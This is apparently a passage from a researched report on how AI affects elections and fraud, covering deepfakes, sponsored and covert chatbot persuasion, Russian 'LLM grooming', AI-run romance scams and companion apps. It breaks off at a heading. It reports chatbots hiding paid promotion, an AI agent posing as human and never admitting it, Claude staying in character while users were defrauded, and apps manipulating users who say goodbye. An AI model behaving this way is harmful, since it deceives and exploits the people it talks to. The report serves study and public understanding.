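*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a test in which researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put the theories to six chatbots: Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek. All six disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning. But half of the replies contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, which a suspicious voter might seize on.

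The tools were much less restrictive with images, audio and video. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes. These included scenes of someone pushing a pile of postal ballots into a drop box and of an invented raid on people registering voters, as well as an official-looking government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the tools sometimes added persuasive details nobody had requested, such as government seals.

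The researchers then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had generated. Some linked the fakes to real events or credited them to real photographers. This may be the most troubling result, because a voter who checks a suspicious picture with a chatbot could become more confident that it is genuine.

A California law that took effect on August 2 requires companies to embed data in AI-generated images that identifies them as AI-generated. When the Brennan Center repeated its test of chatbots after that date, Norden says, only Gemini used this data and improved. Its answers also became less certain, describing the data as one piece of evidence and telling users to look for more. Most of the other chatbots did not check for the data, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New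 Law* (Ahmed, 2026).

In October the researchers repeated their image requests on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements, with ChatGPT now answering requests for pictures of election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Safety therefore got worse in two of the six tools and improved in one, which is a weaker finding than the article's title suggests.

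The tools are also hard to compare with those of 2024. That year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried 40 requests on image generators for its report *Fake Image Factories* and obtained election disinformation in 41% of cases. The Brennan Center used different requests, and the published accounts of its tests give examples but no comparable rate. Both sets of tests show what someone could make, but they did not measure how many people tried or whether voters saw the results.

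### Cheap edits and miscaptioned footage

Sceptics argue that deceivers don't need AI, because they can cut a video misleadingly, slow it down, or attach a false caption to real footage. Researchers call the results "cheapfakes". A Republican congressman's office made and shared one of Biden. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which cheapfakes outnumbered AI-generated content by seven to one.

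People can deceive the public without fabricated images. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* points to Trump's false claim, repeated in speeches, interviews and posts, that illegal immigrants were being brought into the US to vote. In an October 2024 poll, more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting. The poll doesn't show that Trump caused their concern, but he clearly reached far more people than most deepfakes do. PolitiFact also cites research in which AI-generated images spread less widely than traditional memes.

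The reply is that AI has changed who can make a fake, how fast, and of whom. The New Hampshire calls would once have required a good impressionist. Someone who wants to mislead voters on election day can now make a picture that fits the latest rumour within minutes, while a cheapfake requires suitable existing footage. Such footage usually exists for a senator, who appears in thousands of hours of video. Most private citizens haven't been filmed enough for that, but a photograph or a short voice recording is enough to make a deepfake of them.

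Miscaptioned footage can ruin a private person's life too. In December 2020, Trump's allies circulated genuine security video of Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, two election workers in Atlanta, and falsely claimed that it showed them committing fraud. The two women received many threats, and Freeman had to leave her home. A jury later ordered Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, to pay them about $148 million. The accusers could target Freeman and Moss only because a camera had filmed them at work. With an image generator, they could have accused any election worker whose photograph was online.

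The sceptics have the stronger argument about national elections, where the targets are famous, opponents answer quickly and most voters have made up their minds. Their argument is weaker for people who have no press office to rebut a fake. About 30% of American election officials already report threats, abuse or harassment, according to the Brennan Center's regular survey, and a fake that convinces just one dangerous person could put an official at risk. Fraudsters who clone a relative's voice likewise need to deceive only one family, so measuring how far deepfakes spread would miss most of these harms.

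## Steering people through the assistants they use

There are three main ways to steer people through an assistant they already use. The owner can change its training or system prompt. An advertiser can pay the owner for a recommendation, as the manufacturer does in the invented vacuum cleaner case. And an outsider with no access to the assistant can publish claims where it is likely to find them, hoping it will repeat them.

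### Paid recommendations

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far a chatbot can push people towards a sponsored product. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so someone unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

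| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

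The last column shows how accurately participants guessed, on average, which books the system had favoured. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Telling the chatbot to promote sponsored books raised the share of people who picked one from 26.8% to 61.2%. Since there were four ordinary books for every sponsored one, people were then about six times as likely to pick a given sponsored book as a given ordinary one. Without that instruction, replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference. The five models were about equally effective at promoting the books.

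The chatbots often embellished their sales talk but rarely fabricated anything outright. They praised the sponsored books, connected them to what the person had said they liked, and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the alternatives in this way, although something else about those conversations may explain the link.

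Only 22% of participants who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias, as did 15% of those whose chatbot hid its purpose. The people who noticed could usually say which books the chatbot had favoured. To hide the promotion, the chatbot had to tone down its sales talk, which reduced its effect by about 20 percentage points.

The "Sponsored" label may have had a larger effect than the headline result suggests. People chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often with the label, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The researchers also ran the labelled and hidden versions two weeks after the others, so comparing them with the others relies on the two sets of recruits being alike. The low detection score for the labelled version is also hard to interpret. Salvi and colleagues suspect that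 people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments, but some participants may have felt that openly declared promotion isn't bias.

Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups, and the researchers conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. The result could equally mean that participants cared little about the books, since most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books and by 1 point in the search group.

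People buying a car or a pension would presumably take more care, and they could look for other opinions, which the researchers asked participants not to do. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. A real advertiser would promote crime novels to people who like them, and might do better than 61%.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called advertising a "last resort" and its combination with AI "uniquely unsettling". The business reached a revenue rate of $1 billion a year in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. By October, the business had more than 100,000 advertisers and covered 89 countries, according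 to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model helps choose advertisements by inferring what the user wants from several turns of conversation. Advertisers then compete for the space in an auction. Targeting ads this way takes less guesswork than political microtargeting, because someone who has spent ten minutes asking about running shoes for bad knees has already shown what they might buy.

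OpenAI's stated policy is to label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. If the company follows it, ChatGPT with ordinary advertising resembles the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, where promotion had little effect. The 61% figure applies to an assistant whose own advice is for sale. Salvi's team wrote the instructions for that assistant and did not find any company using them.

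A newer product, Sponsored Agents, comes closer. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced in September that the company was testing these agents, which let someone who clicks on an advertisement start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. The customer knows who is paying, much as in the labelled version of the experiment. But an agent that openly represents one shoe company is less able to damage rivals with a few mild caveats, because those work best when the customer thinks the comparison is neutral.

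The commercial temptation will probably grow. A billion dollars a year from more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar per user, and the experiment suggests advertisers would get far more from a recommendation than from a place at the top of a list. Outsiders would struggle to tell if an owner gave in, since they can't see the assistant's instructions or logs.

### Eight weeks of stealth argument

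An owner might use an assistant to spread opinions instead of selling products. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt. The change could reach every user at once, but it was so crude that users noticed almost immediately.

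To find out what a subtler owner could achieve, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant of their own. It could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, and it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After registered voters had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight:

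- The stealth group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. It could bring the policy up at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.
- The control group's assistant had no such instructions.
- The overt group used the same assistant as the control group, then had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

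The researchers chose basic income because covert steering had a good chance of working on that topic. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it can come up in conversations about jobs, taxes or automation.

One overt conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. If the question had been a ballot measure, the overt conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the stealth persuasion by about 1, a difference that could be due to chance.

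The stealth assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks it had done so with only a third of its users, so the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics to every group's version of the platform. Even then, the subject never came up for 40% of the stealth group, and it appeared in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

A simple formula separates the shortage of openings from the weakness of the arguments:

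average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

The assistant argued its assigned side at least once with about 51% of the people who completed the final survey. The estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations, or an average of about 0.035 across everyone who completed it. Reaching everyone would only have doubled the average effect, to about a fifth of the overt conversation's. The passages that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments, but their opinions didn't move any further.

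Forgetting may also have weakened the effect. Among people who had discussed a suitable topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results, and people who talk about the economy the day before a survey may differ from everyone else.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that hidden instructions can persuade people fairly well when the conversation is about the relevant subject. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had secret instructions to present social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

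Compared with the control group, people in the stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, each by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that covert persuasion would drive customers away. The two groups sent about the same number of messages, but the researchers were paying them for at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment couldn't really show whether anyone would have left.

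### Why the two experiments differ

Shoppers come to the assistant with a decision to make. Everyone in the book experiment had to choose a book, the chatbot supplied the options, and they chose minutes after the sales talk. Most of them presumably had no opinion about the particular titles. In the basic income experiment, people came to the assistant for other reasons, so it had to bring up the policy and then argue against a view that most of them already held. Changing their minds about the policy meant deciding that they had been wrong, whereas a shopper gives up nothing by switching from one unfamiliar novel to another.

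Anthropic studied American conversations with Claude during a week in late September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections. According to the figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or one in 10,000, asked for a voting recommendation. A popular assistant could still receive many such requests (100 million conversations would include about 10,000), and nobody has yet tested how a biased answer would affect the people who make them. Velez and colleagues think that people who discuss politics with chatbots are likely to be politically engaged and hard to persuade. That seems right for people who like to argue, but someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may well be undecided.

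### What the field experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues tested one policy, with one set of instructions, for eight weeks. An assistant's owner could instead make it lean slightly to the left or right on hundreds of subjects, which would give it many more chances to influence users. Nobody knows whether the effects would add up to a change in someone's general outlook. The researchers argue that a broad slant would be easier to catch, because auditors could ask the assistant the same questions every week and look for changes. This would work best against a sudden change and less well against a slant that had been there from the start, since auditors would have no earlier, unbiased version to compare it with.

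The owner could also train a model to persuade. The levers study found that post-training could add several points to a chatbot's effect, whereas the stealth assistant was steered only by a system prompt. Its participants had also used it for only four weeks, and had consented to a study in which they might meet persuasive information. People who have confided in an assistant for years might trust it more.

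A larger gap is that the stealth assistant added arguments but didn't systematically control what users saw. An owner could leave out certain sources, rank some news stories above others or give one side's case in more detail, without ever having to introduce a subject. The book experiment, where giving the alternatives less attention was associated with success, suggests that this might work. Every assistant that answers questions about the news has to select sources, and users can't see how it does so. EU DisinfoLab reports that researchers at Agora Digitale Transformation in Berlin put 675 queries about the news to five AI systems in Germany and criticised the lack of transparency in how the systems select their sources. A search engine makes similar choices, but it shows the user a page of competing links.

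Writing assistants also avoid the problem of having few chances to raise a subject, because the user is already writing about it. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some were given an assistant set up to suggest continuations of their text that favoured one side. They were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone, and they leaned towards it in a survey afterwards.

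Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found similar shifts on several public issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it didn't reduce the effect. The suggestions also influenced people more than similar arguments presented as fixed text, perhaps because people who accept a suggestion go on to defend it as their own. Like most persuasion experiments, these assigned the topic and measured opinions soon after the task, so they may overstate how much a biased email program would change its users' opinions over a year. But many people already write with AI suggestions every day, so the owner of such a program wouldn't have to persuade them to start.

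### A false accusation in Texas

Outsiders can't give an assistant instructions, but many assistants search the web before they answer, so a new falsehood can reach users within hours. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a man posing as a former student of Senate candidate James Talarico falsely accused him of misconduct. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported the next day that the real former student had told fact-checkers he wasn't the man in the video. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers.

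The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, and AI Overview supported it with citations that didn't mention the matter. The video did accuse him, so a proper answer had to add that the video was fake. Both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms a month earlier.

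Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that chatbots made the claim seem more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and that they could carry it to a much broader audience than a social media post. The first point is plausible, but the second is unproven because nobody outside Google and Microsoft knows how many people asked their tools about the claim. More than 850,000 people saw the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Brandt also says that the Russian group may not have been targeting chatbots and may have benefited by accident.

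She attributes the failure to a "data void", a subject on which reliable information is scarce or doesn't exist yet. Until journalists have checked a new lie, it is the only information available on the subject. Search engines have had this problem for years, but they at least show users which sites a claim comes from.

### The Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether propagandists can exploit this. Much of the argument concerns Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of nearly 300 websites that pose as news outlets. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to American Sunlight Project figures cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard argued that the sites were meant to influence chatbots more than human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". It tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated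 the network's claims about a third of the time.

One such claim, described by Decode39, was that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying every month while crossing the Tisza River into Hungary to avoid the draft. Eleven Pravda sites spread it, and Claude repeated it to NewsGuard's testers. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths along all of the country's borders in four years.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* challenges NewsGuard's conclusion. The researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. Nearly all the citations were in answers to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers conclude that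 chatbots cite Pravda when they can find no better source, rather than because Russia has groomed them. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

The findings about frequency are useful, but grooming and data voids are largely compatible explanations. A propagandist who wants to influence chatbots would benefit from writing about subjects that nobody else covers, or from inventing subjects. This would produce the same pattern of citations that the researchers found. Their evidence does count against the stronger claim that Pravda has changed what chatbots say about well-covered subjects.

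Later tests have produced very different rates, mainly because they used different questions. The British think tank Demos tested claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard tested recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). For GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers asked Claude and a model from the French company Mistral about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

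| Test | What the questions covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims spread by Pravda | About 33% of answers repeated them |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | A mix of widely debunked and obscure claims | 5% supported them |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | About 17% supported them, 52% refuted them |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Recent false claims from three countries | About 25% failed to debunk them clearly |
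| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |

These figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, which also depends on how often they ask such questions. Few people ask about laboratories in Armenia. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that the earlier audits exaggerated the problem because they used too few questions. In their larger audit, leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less often than previous work had suggested, and even less often when asked general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's version of events, they questioned it more than half the time.

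People who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine instead. NPR asked the same 30 questions of six chatbots and four search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and by this measure the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the claims most of the time. That result is more serious because people see these summaries without choosing to consult an AI. Google objected that such queries are rare and that some of the "failed" answers gave useful context. One of Meta AI's answers included a warning that it couldn't confirm a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France, but only in the sixth paragraph.

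The language people use with an assistant can greatly affect which sources it cites. For *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga collected 18,263 answers from four assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of their English ones and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. The rate didn't rise as the election approached, and the team attributes the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. A citation isn't necessarily an endorsement, but Latvians who ask in Russian would probably see these sources far more often than those who ask in Latvian.

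Developers can exclude known propaganda sites from a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed Pravda and other sanctioned sites. They also filtered Russian text by topic, because most of it comes from Russia, where the law punishes people for contradicting the state on certain subjects. Removing sites from the training data doesn't protect an assistant that later finds them through a web search.

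Censorship may influence chatbots more than planted articles do. NPR also reports on a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language can influence chatbots without targeting them. Blocklists don't solve this problem, because they can't replace critical articles that were never written.

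## Fraud and influence through simulated relationships

People give friends and partners money, time and secrets that they would refuse a stranger. Criminals have long exploited this by posing as someone's friend or lover, but somebody has to write to each target day after day. Language models can now do much of that writing.

### From first contact to the request

The most detailed account of the business comes from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, who interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, predominantly survivors of trafficking into scam compounds in Southeast Asia. The researchers studied "romance-baiting", which combines a fake romance or friendship with a fake investment. In outline, it works like this:

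1. Contact. Workers message large numbers of strangers and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply.
2. Trust. For weeks or months, a worker writes to the target in the character of someone attractive and successful, and takes a close interest in the target's life.
3. Dependence. The conversation becomes part of the target's day. It has usually moved to a private messaging app, where the platform on which they met can't see it.
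4. Request. Senior staff take over and steer the target to a fake investment site that displays invented profits. They keep asking for money until the target runs out or breaks off contact.

Most of the labour in this process goes into first contact and building trust. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on these stages. Asking for money takes much less time, but gangs leave it to their most skilled people because a mistake then wastes weeks of work.

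The cost of conversation also protects some people. A gang profits from pursuing a target only if the chance of a payment, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of the conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptical person has a 1 in 200 chance of paying $5,000. That person is worth $25 to the gang on average, which wouldn't cover weeks of a worker's time but might cover AI-written messages. Insiders said in 2025 that AI wasn't yet cheap enough, because trafficked labour still cost less than access to the models.

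The gangs mostly used AI to help their workers. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said staff used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate, improve their writing style and draft replies from the chat history. A few gangs were testing ways for one worker to handle many more conversations at once, but no insider described an AI that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself.

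### A week of messages from an AI

Gressel and colleagues recruited 32 volunteers, mainly through a university, to exchange WhatsApp messages with two strangers for seven days. The volunteers thought both strangers were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both strangers tried to win the volunteer's trust through friendly, platonic conversation, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

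Ten volunteers dropped out for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Of the 22 who finished, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked. The volunteers reported more emotional trust in the AI and felt more connected to it, though they didn't rate it as clearly more reliable. They sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages.

This is striking for a machine posing as a person, but the compliance figures are weak evidence that AI is better at this than people. Ten volunteers complied with the AI and four with the human, and chance could produce a gap nearly that large in so small a group. The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have complied because they preferred the productivity app.

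The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who did the work as part of their regular duties. Professional scammers would probably have done better, since they have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

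The experiment is better evidence that an AI can keep up the pretence of being human. Some volunteers had doubts during the week, but nearly all of them accepted the AI's explanations. It once forgot a volunteer's name, and the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent's instructions to three models and asked each one 100 times, in various ways, whether it was an AI, and never got an admission.

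When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. The result also suggests that the conversations contained clues people could have noticed if they had been looking, but people who hope they have met someone have little reason to look for signs of an AI.

### Dating apps full of AI characters

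By April 2026, at least one company was using AI to hold such conversations without a person writing the messages. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Writing that many by hand would have taken about 280 workers, each sending one message a minute for ten hours a day.

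About a quarter of the profiles belonged to gig workers, who handled live video calls and followed users on social media so that anyone who checked would find a real person. A second AI model suggested replies for these workers to send. The software also faked likes and profile visits, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

The studio earned money from the conversations themselves, by charging users for messages and matches beyond a limited allowance, rather than from a fake investment at the end. This makes the fraud hard to recognise from within a conversation. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and a single exchange gave no sign that the user was paying to talk to someone who didn't exist. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress,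 but stayed in character.

Anthropic doesn't say how much the users spent, or how many of the 25,000 spent anything. The case shows that AI can sustain the conversations on a large scale, and that real people still helped make the apps look authentic.

In February 2026, OpenAI exposed a scam dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Paid advertisements on social media led targets to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where a mix of automation and people using ChatGPT took over, and targets had to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions". The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write daily reports estimating how much more they might take from each target. OpenAI thinks the advertisements were a key reason that people engaged with the scam, so the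 scammers needed a way to find people as well as better conversation.

Some scams don't rely on affection. In a second operation, probably also in Cambodia, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had already lost to fraud, and charged fees in advance. They used ChatGPT to sound like American lawyers and to produce a fake bar association card. In an investment scam that OpenAI had reported a year earlier, scammers often approached American men in the medical professions by replying to their posts about golf.

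Meta also reports that scammers use AI at the contact stage. It acted against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud. In a joint operation with the US Department of Justice, the Thai police and others, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other assets and contributed information that led to 63 arrests. But it sees signs that scam compounds under pressure are moving to other countries. Gressel's team expects raids to make automation more attractive, since software doesn't require captive workers or a building to hold them.

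### Borrowing a relationship that already exists

A criminal who can imitate someone the target already trusts can skip the weeks of building trust. The best-known method is voice cloning. In a "distress" call, the criminal uses a cloned voice to make it seem that a relative is in trouble and needs money at once. In the listening tests described earlier, people usually took a clone and the real voice for the same speaker, which suggests that many clones are good enough for this kind of fraud.

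Those tests don't directly measure whether parents would recognise a fake of their own child's voice, which is what matters for fraud. Familiarity with the voice should help them, but fear, a short call and a poor line would make it harder. Unlike people taking a listening test, parents who think their child is in danger may not be trying to judge whether the voice is real.

Text can work the same way. The operators who impersonated the Iranian activist mentioned earlier had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then write to his contacts as him. By copying his writing style, they exploited the trust he had earned from those contacts. Anthropic linked the impersonation to the exiled People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran.

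The operators mainly gathered information. They analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The impersonating accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts. No one has measured whether this changed anyone's mind, but the operators gained either way by learning what people had said in confidence to a man they knew. The contacts also ran a risk they hadn't agreed to, because files on the political views of people in Iran would endanger them if the authorities obtained the files.

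Intelligence work can also involve building a relationship from scratch. Anthropic found a China-based operator who knew no Arabic but used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude wrote in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived, while the operator offered money for reports on the units. The operator had also used Claude to identify people under strain from debt or separation from their families. Claude refused some of the requests, including one for covert interrogation. A few years ago, this work would have required a fluent speaker with plenty of time, much as romance fraud did.

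### How much of the loss involves AI

American agencies publish the most detailed figures. The table lists romance fraud and the FTC's figures by type alongside the FBI totals for 2025 given earlier. The FTC's investment figure comes from the Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, and the losses from romance fraud complaints that mention AI come from SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*.

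| Type of fraud | Losses reported to the FBI | Losses reported to the FTC | FBI losses labelled "AI Related" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All types | $20.9 billion | $15.9 billion | $893 million (4%) |
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $7.9 billion | $632 million (7%) |
| Romance | $929 million | About $1.5 billion | $19 million (2%) |

The FTC (2026) reports that losses to romance scams rose by 22% in 2025. Its notice gives the total as "$1.48 million", which must be an error for $1.48 billion. The two agencies' figures can't be added because some victims report to both.

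Neither agency has a category for simulated relationships, and the romance row probably misses most of them. If a scammer spends two months as someone's girlfriend and then recommends a fake trading site, the loss may well count as investment fraud. People who filed complaints with the FBI lost $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams, which often begin on dating apps, on social media or with a text message. Reported losses to relationship fraud therefore total between about $1 billion and several times that. Many other victims are too ashamed to report their losses. In Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings says he was too ashamed to tell most of his family.

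The share that involves AI is even less certain, because the FBI's label relies on what victims mention, and victims have no way of knowing that a scammer wrote with ChatGPT's help. All 34 insiders in Gressel's later interviews described that kind of use, while only 2% of reported romance losses carry the label. The insiders weren't a random sample of scammers, but the contrast is good evidence that the label misses a great deal of AI use in this type of fraud.

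That still doesn't show how much money AI adds. The gangs were making a lot of money before they had language models, and a scammer who uses ChatGPT to polish a message might have got the same payment with a clumsier one. Estimating AI's contribution would require comparing what similar scammers take with and without it, which is hard to do because criminals don't disclose their earnings.

The figures also don't show that AI is especially effective against older people. According to PPC Land, complainants aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39%, but they also reported about 37% of all losses. They filed only 14% of the AI-related complaints, compared with 20% of all complaints, perhaps because they are less likely to suspect that AI was involved.

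### Companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell conversation with an AI character as friendship, romance or support. Unlike users of the fake dating apps, their users know that the character is software. But the business incentive is similar. Most of these companies earn money from subscriptions, advertisements or in-app purchases, and they earn more when people stay longer.

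*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users say goodbye to a companion app. In three sets of real conversations, between 12% and 23% included a farewell, and the share passed half in some of the longest ones. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave and gives the app a chance to respond.

The researchers tested six popular apps by sending each one 200 farewells, each after a short conversation. Two of the researchers then judged whether each app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

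| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

In the most common kind, about a third of the total, the character suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it claimed that it would suffer, pressed for an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In about one in eight, it acted as if the user couldn't leave without its permission.

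The paper's summary reports that apps used these tactics in 37% of "1,200 real farewells". This is misleading because GPT-4o played the users, and because the 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app. Including Flourish would lower the figure to 31%. The audit shows how the apps reply to a new user after four exchanges, but it is weak evidence of how often actual customers see such messages.

The study also doesn't show that the companies designed the replies. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users create Character.ai's characters. Someone who creates a possessive vampire may want it to object when people leave. This is a reasonable defence for a platform that hosts such characters, but a weaker one for Replika, which gives each user a single companion and still produced manipulative replies in 31% of cases. Flourish's result suggests that a companion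 app doesn't need manipulative replies.

### What the appeals do

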